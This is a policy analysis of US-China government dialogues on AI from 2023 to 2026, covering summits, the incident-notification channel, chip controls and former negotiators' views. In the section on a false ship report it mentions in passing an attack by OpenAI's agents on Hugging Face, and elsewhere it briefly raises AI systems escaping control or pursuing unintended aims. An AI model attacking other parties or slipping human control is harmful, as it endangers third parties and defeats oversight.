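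China also cannot count on support from every developing country. Seven of the 11 BRICS members have signed the WAICO agreement, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. India wants to speak for developing countries itself. In September 2026 the BRICS leaders welcomed the Shanghai conference in their joint declaration but did not mention WAICO.

### China and calls to slow down

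None of these proposals calls for a pause in AI development or a limit on how capable models may become. In his July speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Two months earlier, Xie Feng had recommended that the two countries "check brakes before setting off", which would add precautions without stopping development.

Chinese suspicion of slowdown proposals was clear by September 2026. Writing before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Kimmel cited a recent opinion article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. He also discussed Plan A, a proposal for the two countries to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise and is reluctant to accept the openness the deal would require.

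China could object to a pause by citing its 2023 Initiative, which states that every country has an equal right to develop AI. A pause would hold everyone at their current level, so whoever was ahead would stay ahead, and American chip controls could widen the gap if they continued during the pause. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for relief from those controls in return for agreeing to a pause.

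The nuclear test ban is a mixed precedent for a pause in AI. China accepted the ban although it had conducted far fewer tests than the United States, which shows that a country can agree to a freeze while it is behind. But China stopped testing only after the other nuclear powers had done so. A pause in AI would also be harder to monitor, because training a model does not produce the seismic waves that are used to detect nuclear tests.

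## US-China government talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

While promoting its own AI institutions, China also held direct talks with the United States. Only two rounds of AI talks between officials are publicly known, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. The presidents have done more than the delegations, agreeing that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, that officials should hold regular talks on AI, and that the two governments need a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

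### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start the talks when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems. The South China Morning Post had reported that the presidents would also promise to limit AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but they announced no such promise.

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which reportedly also included officials from the agencies that plan and regulate technology in China.

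Each government published a short summary. The White House said the delegations had compared their approaches to AI safety, and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The American summary did not mention export controls. China's Foreign Ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and had asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance.

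Two Americans have since described the meeting more bluntly. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts to outline the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about controls on AI chips. Singer (2026) gives much the same account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* and concludes that the two delegations had expected different conversations.

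McGuire was well placed to know what happened, but he also uses the episode to argue for tighter chip controls. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, does not name his sources, so his version may not be independent of McGuire's. China's own summary supports their main point by confirming that the delegation protested against the restrictions, but it does not show that China had nothing to say about risk. No Chinese participant seems to have published a detailed account. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) mentions only that the talks covered the risks of military AI.

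China had a reason to raise chip controls at a meeting about AI, since Chinese companies and officials, according to McGuire, have repeatedly called them the biggest constraint on the country's AI development. But the American experts had come to discuss dangerous models and had nothing to offer on chips. Singer notes that a "chips for safety" trade, with looser controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024. The missile talks of the 1990s had run into a similar problem over Taiwan.

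### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again on 16 November 2024, in Lima. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. They also agreed that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement came six months after Geneva and a year after San Francisco. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting with producing it, but the meeting was probably only part of the reason, because Washington was also pursuing the idea elsewhere. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in early May 2024, before the Geneva meeting, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

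The agreement required little change from the United States, because American policy already contained the rule it was asking China to accept. It also required little change from China, where the Central Military Commission keeps tight control of nuclear weapons and the party leadership has no obvious reason to let software launch them. Because China promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, it also has less need to save a few seconds by removing people from the decision.

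The presidents could agree on one sentence without either government having to reveal the size of its arsenal, admit inspectors, give up a weapon or restart the nuclear consultations that China had suspended in July.

The sentence does not restrict most uses of AI in nuclear forces. For example, early-warning software could mistake a space rocket for an incoming missile and give officers ten minutes' warning. If their leader believed the warning and ordered a strike, a human would still have made the decision. A stricter rule would have to cover the warning software, and both militaries would probably resist it. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, wants the two countries to agree on more detailed limits, but he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic.

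McGuire calls the agreement sensible and important but doubts that it can serve as a model. He thinks nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one", because China and the United States would not willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. Two years later, an American official claimed that the two countries had agreed on something much broader.

### The Beijing summit and the New York round

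The AI talks stopped for two years, then returned to the agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to establish a dialogue between the two governments. It gave no details of the subjects.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen.

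Just before the summit, Singer wrote that the prospects were better than in 2024. American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to match them soon. Chinese researchers were also taking extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's.

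Two Chinese scholars, neither of whom speaks for the government, were also interested, within limits. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warned that one country could misread another's malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, which is a reason for governments to have a way to call each other and explain. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two governments to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

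Officials finally discussed AI in New York on 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Bessent led the American one. According to Huxiu, they and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met for eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters.

AI took up only part of that time, because the other subjects of this eighth round of US-China economic and trade consultations included tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the two countries' trade truce. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the talks covered AI but does not describe any proposals. China's Commerce Ministry called them the "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description places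 the Geneva meeting in a separate series.

### One dialogue under two names

The White House and the Chinese government announced the results of Xi's visit separately, within hours of each other. The table compares the American fact sheet, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), with the Chinese version from Xinhua.

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
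|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Purpose | To discuss the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Emergency contact | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Term for the technology | Both countries agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

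Trump had told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his government would now call AI "super intelligence". The White House said that China had agreed to use the term too. But according to Huxiu, Chinese officials kept writing "artificial intelligence", and when reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about the new name, its spokesman said China respected the American wording but did not say that China would adopt it.

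Trump uses "superintelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general, while in technical usage it ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The difference could matter if the governments ever write more detailed rules. If a Chinese company's present-day model damaged an American power grid, Washington would presumably call that an SI incident, but a lawyer could argue that it was not one under the older, technical definition.

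The difference in dates is smaller. A meeting in November would have met both deadlines, but one in October would have met only the American one.

Neither text defines an incident. Huxiu cites American press reports that the channel would be for dangerous events that could seriously threaten national security, and points out that nobody has said who would decide whether an event qualifies. Bessent said the two countries had agreed to establish the channel, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it a concept. When reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the channel, the spokesman referred them to "the competent authorities".

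Little had changed by the Shenzhen meeting in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two governments had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, though its scope and operation were still unclear.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September, two days before the New York talks, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The incident took place in the Middle East that spring, during the American war with Iran. CNN relied on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

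An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which commanders normally trust, and circulated it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was carrying.

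Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* says that four sources told CNN the US military had moved to intercept a Chinese ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two that aircraft were already in the air. Only one said that the AI-generated report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". Officials called off the operation after they examined the intelligence more closely.

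In the Huxiu commentary, Wang Zhiyuan says he believes this incident led to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. He points to the order of events: CNN published its report on 18 September, officials met on 20 September, and the governments announced the results on 26 September. He acknowledges that neither government has linked the incident to either one. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the incident.

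Trump and Xi had already agreed to the dialogue in May, so Wang's inference about it is weak. The inference is more plausible for the channel, which was not part of the May announcement. American officials knew about the error months before CNN did, and it could have made them more eager for a way to reach Beijing quickly. But accidents with commercial AI systems over the summer, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, gave them other reasons to want one.

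A call to Beijing might not have settled the matter. In 1993 the United States insisted on searching the *Yinhe* despite Jiang Zemin's personal assurance about its cargo. The United States was wrong then and wrong again in 2026, when American officials could correct the error only by checking their own evidence.

### What changes when economic officials lead

Responsibility for the talks has moved from the diplomats and national security staff who handled them in Geneva to the officials who negotiate tariffs. UDN reported in November that preparations for the next round were also taking place within the economic and trade mechanism.

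The most obvious change is in seniority. He Lifeng is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, whereas Yang Tao headed one department of a ministry. His rank probably makes He better able to make promises for the ministries that supervise technology companies, and to find out quickly whether Xi would accept a proposal. Bessent is a cabinet secretary, and Trump listens to him.

The economic officials also meet regularly, whereas the Geneva delegations held one round of talks and two years passed before the next. He Lifeng and Bessent already had reason to meet several times a year, so they could add AI to an existing agenda without arranging separate talks.

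That may also make the talks harder to suspend. China lost little when it suspended nuclear and military talks because of disputes over Taiwan, but it would lose much more by halting the economic talks. However, a quarrel over trade could now damage the AI talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months during Xi's visit. The truce runs until 10 January 2027.

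A greater weakness is the lack of technical expertise. Treasury officials understand attacks on banks, which Bessent had publicly warned AI could make possible, but they don't test models for dangerous biological knowledge. The Americans had brought specialists to Geneva, but public accounts of the New York talks don't name any who attended. If Bessent and He want their teams to compare testing methods, they will need to include people from laboratories and regulators.

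Military AI is also outside He's authority, because he is a vice premier of the State Council, which does not command the armed forces. His delegation is unlikely to have instructions to negotiate about nuclear command or autonomous drones.

Huxiu takes Bessent's role as a sign that Washington sees AI incidents mainly as a threat to economic security. A simpler explanation is that Bessent already had a working relationship with He Lifeng and wanted to run the talks, though both explanations may be true.

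### Chip controls and accusations of copying

The Americans have tried to keep chips out of the AI talks. Greer said after the New York round that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu. McGuire and Singer support this approach and argue that the United States should not relax the controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety.

Chinese officials do not accept that AI cooperation and export controls are separate subjects. In an editorial on 12 November, two days after Bessent set out his agenda for the next talks, China Daily said it was contradictory for Washington to call for cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports to China.

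The controls give Washington leverage, since McGuire estimates that in 2026 China will produce chips with only about 2 percent of the AI computing power available to American companies. But how much Washington could gain by easing them depends on the chip. China could already buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier processor, under licence. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies were ordering very few, which he attributed to their efforts to develop their own. Offering more H200s would therefore gain Washington little.

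Chinese companies had a better source of computing power in Southeast Asia, where they rented time in data centres with American chips they could not import. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted this remote access too. Beijing called the move "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, and threatened countermeasures. The new rules have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

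Bessent could not easily have traded these rules away, because the Commerce Department administers them under Howard Lutnick, with whom he had publicly disagreed over chips. After Shenzhen, Bessent played down the disagreement and said that all officials would follow Trump's instructions.

On 8 September three American security agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, Huxiu reports. Distillation means training a weaker model on a strong model's answers to large numbers of questions, which saves much of the cost of developing the same abilities. China's Foreign Ministry said on 9 September that the country's AI progress was its own work and told Washington to stop making groundless accusations.

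The New York talks still went ahead less than two weeks later, but the accusations limit what the Americans can safely discuss. A detailed account of how testers get a model to reveal dangerous knowledge could help a rival extract that knowledge. Singer suggests that the two governments compare how they organise tests but not share the prompts that make models disclose sensitive data, or the specialised biological knowledge in them.

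The accusations also complicate Bessent's original aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and Xi publicly supports open-source AI. If a company published a model with hacking abilities copied from an American one, criminals could use it. Beijing may be moving towards some limits of its own, as it has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or that companies have trained with sensitive data. Such controls would serve Bessent's aim even if China adopted them only to protect itself.

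### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the next talks to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. This agenda was wider than the one he had announced in May.

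Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The same day, they joined Vladimir Putin in a separate declaration that promised talks on nuclear risks. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding about AI in war.

Bessent described the scope of the agreement in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that neither country should launch a major operation without human involvement.

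The first rule would cover a drone that picks a single truck to attack, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. A commander who approved an operation and then let hundreds of drones choose their own targets would break the first rule but could claim to have followed the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike, and notes that the American government has not explained what counts as enough human involvement.

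The Chinese readout is much vaguer. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He did not mention military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the understanding Bessent described. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

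Bessent's account is still plausible. China has said for years that humans should control weapons systems, so Xi could have agreed with Trump on the principle without changing Chinese policy. He might have found it harder to sign a text that the Chinese military had not approved. In 2024 both governments published the nuclear commitment, which made it easy to quote back to either of them. In 2026, by contrast, China can say that Xi was speaking only about AI safety in general.

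Until Beijing confirms the understanding, McGuire's view that nuclear weapons are a special case still stands. Even if Beijing confirmed the weaker rule, that would not really refute him, because neither military would have to give up much to follow the rule.

The ship incident shows another limit of such a rule. Humans were involved throughout. An analyst requested and circulated the assessment, and officers prepared the boarding party. They nearly acted on a machine's mistake because the report looked reliable. Officials checked the evidence in time to stop the operation, but a promise of human involvement does not require that check.

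### The round planned for 27 November

UDN reported before the Shenzhen meeting that the two governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Their teams had been working out the agenda and participant list, partly online. No official announcement of that date is known, but the month matched the September agreement. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next round as due that month.

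No report has emerged that the meeting took place, which is a little surprising because economic officials usually publicise their meetings. When American and Chinese negotiators discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, China's Commerce Ministry published a summary the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The summary gave little detail but confirmed that the talks had happened.

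The governments may have postponed the AI round because of the new chip rules, failed to agree on an agenda, or met without announcing it. A postponement is plausible because the tone between them was worsening. On 30 November American agencies warned companies about growing risks in China, and on 4 December the Chinese Foreign Ministry condemned American export controls as a "technological iron curtain". But the farm talks had gone ahead a week after the chip rules, so Beijing was not refusing all economic meetings. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could set a new date or report on a round already held.

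## What former officials say about negotiating with China

The governments have published little about their AI talks, so people who have negotiated with Chinese delegations are among the better sources on what further rounds might achieve. Most of them agree that some dangers are worth discussing, but they disagree about whether China will accept real limits and who caused past failures.

### Kimmel's survey of 2026

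Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate twelve topics for government talks on AI. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts and former officials. Each person scored every topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, given the many ways US-China talks fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

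Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics was valuable, but the former officials rated only two above 50 percent for feasibility. These were nuclear risk and using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II and AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought them more urgent.

Four topics led when Kimmel combined the two measures:

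- the risk that AI models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Of these, only nuclear risk had also passed 50 percent among the former officials, so they evidently thought talks on biological weapons, for example, were more likely to fail than succeed. Kimmel still favours starting with the first three, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align.

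The group of former officials is so small that if one of them changed one score by one point, the group's average would move by 3.6 percentage points, counting a score of 1 as zero and 5 as 100 percent. A topic just above 50 percent could easily have ended up below it.

Kimmel found the former officials through contacts from his years as a diplomat, and the others through contacts and referrals. Some of the former officials may have attended the same failed meetings, so their seven answers may not be independent. People who give their time to unofficial dialogues presumably believe that dialogue works. Since all seven former officials were American, their feasibility scores are partly guesses about what Beijing would accept.

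A negotiator therefore can't use the survey to judge how likely any topic is to succeed. The survey is better evidence about the disagreement between the two groups, which was mostly over feasibility. To persuade former diplomats like these, an AI safety researcher probably needs to spend less time on how dangerous AI is and more on why talks about it would continue through the next dispute over Taiwan.

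### Arms control as a struggle

McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks good intentions and careful preparation won't be enough. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe the Soviet Union contributed to its own decline by making concessions to the United States. McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on Chinese AI the same way. He thinks it will agree to one only if it doubts that it can catch up with the United States and fears being punished for cheating.

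Other sources support his description of Chinese thinking. According to an article in Lawfare, China believes the superpowers have often used nuclear arms control to restrain it. In a 2021 speech to Chinese arms control specialists, Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator in the test ban talks, recalled the "battlefields of arms control negotiations" and said that the work must help modernise China's defences. Pekingnology published the speech as *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*.

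A government that sees arms control as a contest can still sign an agreement when the terms suit it. Sha's favourite example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He says the superpowers first planned to destroy only their missiles in Europe, and that China rallied Asian governments until the plan also covered those in Asia. He may exaggerate China's part, but he clearly approves of the treaty. The United States also puts its own forces first. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy in 2020, told the Senate that it should decide what forces the country needs before negotiating significant limits (Billingslea, *Arms Race 2.0*, 2025).

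McGuire's other explanation is that Chinese leaders have had no experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. He says American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantial until the crisis. Nine months after it, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. In his view, the crisis gave their leaders a sense of responsibility for preventing a catastrophe.

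In his Wilson Center interview, Sha says China was the only country to live for decades under a real threat of nuclear attack. He cites the Korean War, the crises of 1954–55 and 1958, and a later threat from the Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev. He says these threats forced China to get its own nuclear weapons.

In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union could each do terrible damage to the other, so both had a reason to want restraint. China's formative nuclear crisis came in the 1950s, when it had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an American threat, and its leaders learned that weakness was dangerous. An AI disaster might have a similar effect. If a foreign AI system crippled Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might first try harder to catch up and only later consider shared limits.

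### Sullivan's case for government talks

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser while McGuire worked at the National Security Council, is more hopeful. He bases his case largely on the 2024 statement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) says this single sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risks, and Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies. Agreeing to the statement meant taking a different position from Moscow, so it had a diplomatic downside for Beijing, if not a military one.

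Sullivan thinks the United States and China face enough of the same dangers from AI to justify regular talks between senior officials. Terrorists could use AI to attack power grids or design biological weapons. Military AI systems could start a conflict by accident, automated trading could crash markets, and a powerful system might pursue aims that its creators did not intend.

He doesn't expect AI agreements to look like nuclear treaties. Inspectors can count missiles but can't easily discover everything an algorithm can do. The same model can help both a medical researcher and a weapons designer. Private companies build the technology, at least in the United States, and experts disagree about how fast it will improve. The threats also come from criminals and from AI itself, whereas nuclear treaties dealt mainly with states threatening other states.

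McGuire and Sullivan both want the United States to stay ahead in AI, and both see a shared interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. They disagree mainly about timing. McGuire thinks serious negotiations will fail until the American lead is much wider, although he accepts that a narrow dialogue could build useful relationships. Sullivan wants to start now because he expects progress to be slow.

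The 2024 statement put no limit on China's AI development, so it doesn't settle their argument. But it took a year to reach, which is a problem for both of them. McGuire estimates that AI models double in capability every four months, which would make them eight times as capable after a year. An agreement on a particular kind of model could be out of date before the presidents announced it. Waiting for more leverage would make this worse. Starting early would help only if the negotiators could work much faster than they did in 2024.

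### What the nuclear negotiators describe

Mallory Stewart led the American delegation at the November 2023 nuclear consultation with China, and described it five months later to Kimball and Giacomo (2024) in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*. She said the Chinese delegation had brought questions but no proposals, and could not answer many of her questions. She had asked how China's build-up fitted its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and why China was developing the ability to launch on warning of an attack after saying in 2019 that it did not need to.

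Stewart called the meeting constructive and thought part of the trouble was a disagreement over basic concepts, because Americans regard openness about nuclear forces as stabilising. Her interviewers noted that China had since proposed an agreement on no first use, and asked whether this showed interest in reducing risks. Stewart said she would discuss the proposal, but only alongside American ideas such as missile launch notices.

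Each government could claim that the other had ignored it. American officials said China had given no "substantive response" to three of their proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. A Chinese perspective published by the Arms Control Association (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the United States "never took Chinese concerns seriously". Both complaints could be true, since a government can ignore another's proposals while making its own.

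Billingslea can say less about how Chinese officials negotiate, because they refused to join his talks. In June 2020 he invited China to meet American and Russian officials in Vienna. China's Foreign Ministry declined the next day, and he publicly mocked its "Great Wall of Secrecy" (Arms Control Association, *No Progress Toward Extending New START*). He now argues that any new nuclear agreement must cover China.

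But Billingslea also supports modest measures, including launch notices and a promise not to interfere with the satellites that monitor weapons. He says that he and Rose Gottemoeller essentially wrote the chapter on risk reduction in a bipartisan commission's report. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, according to Baker (2024). That a Trump envoy and an Obama negotiator agreed on risk reduction suggests that this part of an American offer might survive a change of president.

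Many American officials also believe that strength gets China to negotiate. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state in Trump's first term, argued in general terms for using strength to revive arms control (Ford, *Leveraging Strength into Peace*, 2024). In March 2026 the State Department's head of arms control told senators that new weapons, including 150 B-21 bombers, would prod China to negotiate (Salem, *Arms control head says continued weapons modernization will grab China's "attention"*, 2026). McGuire's argument for chip controls is similar. These officials most want limits on China's nuclear forces, and China has so far accepted none.

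James Timbie, a former State Department adviser, said in October 2023 that American diplomats should look for Chinese officials willing to talk, even ones outside the Politburo and the Central Military Commission, rather than be content to blame China for the lack of talks (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2023). Sha's experience in 1995, when he persuaded Beijing to change his instructions on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suggests that such officials can matter, though they are less likely to help when the army objects.

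Thomas Countryman, the chair of the Arms Control Association's board, said in March 2026 that there was "no shortage of good ideas" but that none of the three nuclear powers was actively pursuing a serious negotiation (The Star, *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*, 2026). Winston Lord, a former American ambassador, expects treaties like those with Moscow to be very difficult and puts more faith in military exchanges and rules for preventing accidents (China Focus, *Ambassador Winston Lord*).

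### Chinese complaints about unequal demands and broken promises

Chinese negotiators have their own reasons for distrust. Sha says in his Wilson Center interview that foreign powers wrote the main treaties before China took its seat at the United Nations, and that the United States kept China under sanctions for decades. He calls China "history sensitive". In his 2021 speech, he complained that the United States pressed China to disarm without asking the same of its allies, Britain and France.

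Sha also questioned whether the United States keeps its commitments. He said it had left the nuclear agreement with Iran while China, Russia and the Europeans stayed in, and had loosened restrictions on South Korea's missiles while expecting China to follow the missile suppliers' rules. He added that the United States had done nothing practical in return after North Korea blew up its nuclear test site.

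His complaint about Iran is the most convincing. Washington negotiated that agreement and then abandoned it under a new president, so a Chinese official can reasonably ask how long the next American promise will last. His complaint about missiles is weaker because he combines it with objections to American missile defences and planned deployments in Asia. The suppliers' rules cover exports and do not stop a government from deploying its own missiles abroad.

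Fu Cong made a similar argument when he headed the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, saying that American hostility forced China to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal. China would join talks with Washington and Moscow only if the United States committed to cutting its arsenal to about China's level, according to Lo in the South China Morning Post. Some American analysts, including McKeon and Melamed in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, agree that unequal limits would give China little incentive to sign.

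Sha's positions are both tougher and more flexible than official policy. He suggested that China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first should no longer cover the United States unless Washington made the same promise or stopped undermining China's strategic security. The government instead kept the promise unconditional in its 2025 white paper. Sha also proposed that China declare it would "surely participate" in nuclear disarmament and eventually accept verification, provided the United States first made enough progress in cutting its own arsenal.

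Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is probably the best-known retired Chinese diplomat to call for cooperation on AI. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she urged countries to work together on catastrophic risks, according to AI Safety in China. The former American officials in Kimmel's survey also thought cooperation on AI risks was valuable.

Chinese negotiators could fully agree with American officials about the danger of biological weapons and still reject the export controls that Washington considers part of the answer. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan University scholar, supports talks on subjects such as cyberattacks and autonomous systems that escape control. But she warned in May 2026 that "AI security" must not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

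### What Track II dialogues do

In a Track II dialogue, participants can test ideas without committing their governments. David Edelman, a former American official, has taken part in talks on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which have run for seven years. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he says governments keep "total deniability". Officials can adopt any useful ideas from the participants, and if an idea proves embarrassing, they can say that nobody in the room spoke for them.

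Track II participants also have more time than officials to study a technical problem, and they can keep meeting during some political disputes. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) recommends Track II dialogue to reduce nuclear risks and describes a meeting in July 2025, a year after China halted the official nuclear consultations.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, counts twelve such dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel, though some may not include Americans. In May 2024, while officials were meeting in Geneva, another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, took part. He told DefenseScoop (2024) that the purpose was to have candid discussions that governments might not be able to have officially.

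It is hard to establish what these groups have passed to governments, because the talks are deniable and a government that borrows an idea need not say where it came from. Edelman says Chinese participants worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and that he has heard from Beijing that technology is moving too fast for the government to keep up. An American official planning an agenda would want to know both. But neither Edelman nor Ryan Hass, the Brookings scholar who interviews him, credits their dialogue with a particular government agreement.

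The most detailed Chinese account comes from Liu Chong, a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, who attended nuclear weapons talks in Shanghai in March 2024, the first in-person session of a 20-year-old dialogue since the pandemic. In an article translated by Sinification as *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, he writes that American scholars had said in earlier sessions that their country could privately accept being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. In Shanghai, a well-known American scholar said the United States could accept retaliation with a few warheads but not with dozens or hundreds.

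Liu found this alarming. He argues that a larger Chinese nuclear force would make the United States less tempted to strike first, without making China any more likely to do so. He reasons that if Americans still objected to such a force, they might want to keep the option of attacking or threatening China. His argument leaves out another American worry, that a larger nuclear arsenal might make China feel safer using conventional force against Taiwan.

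The Shanghai meeting shows that Track II talks can be both useful and dangerous. Liu learned that he could no longer rely on an assumption from earlier talks. But the American scholar did not speak for Washington, and if Chinese officials took the remark as a hint about US policy, they might build more weapons because of one person's opinion. Sullivan considers unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for government ones. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also called for official AI talks to resume.

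### How far to trust these accounts

Former officials describe the 2024 Geneva talks differently. Sullivan says the officials who met there identified important risks that needed more work. McGuire remembers the Americans trying to discuss those risks while the Chinese complained about chips. Hass, who worked on China in government before joining Brookings, calls the talks "shambolic" and says the delegations arrived with different expectations because nobody had done the diplomatic preparation.

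The former officials' current positions may affect what they emphasise. Sullivan is defending a policy he helped to run, and McGuire is arguing for tighter export controls. Hass takes part in a dialogue whose value depends partly on whether official talks are worth preparing for. Their accounts may still be accurate, but claims that more than one of them makes, such as McGuire and Hass's point about mismatched expectations, are probably more reliable than claims that only one makes.

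Hindsight is another problem, because former officials may now find it easier to say that failure was inevitable. But judgements made at the time are not always better. In July 2020, when American officials had an incentive to see progress, Billingslea thought a Chinese official's statement sounded "a little bit like we're pre-negotiating", according to the Washington Examiner's *US believes China willing to talk about 'dangerous' nuclear arms buildup* (2020), but no negotiation followed.

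Many of the Americans also learned arms control by dealing with Moscow. Gottemoeller negotiated New START with Russia, and McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in Trump's first term. They know what a verified treaty requires, but their experience may lead them to treat the Soviet path as normal and China's reluctance as a departure from it.

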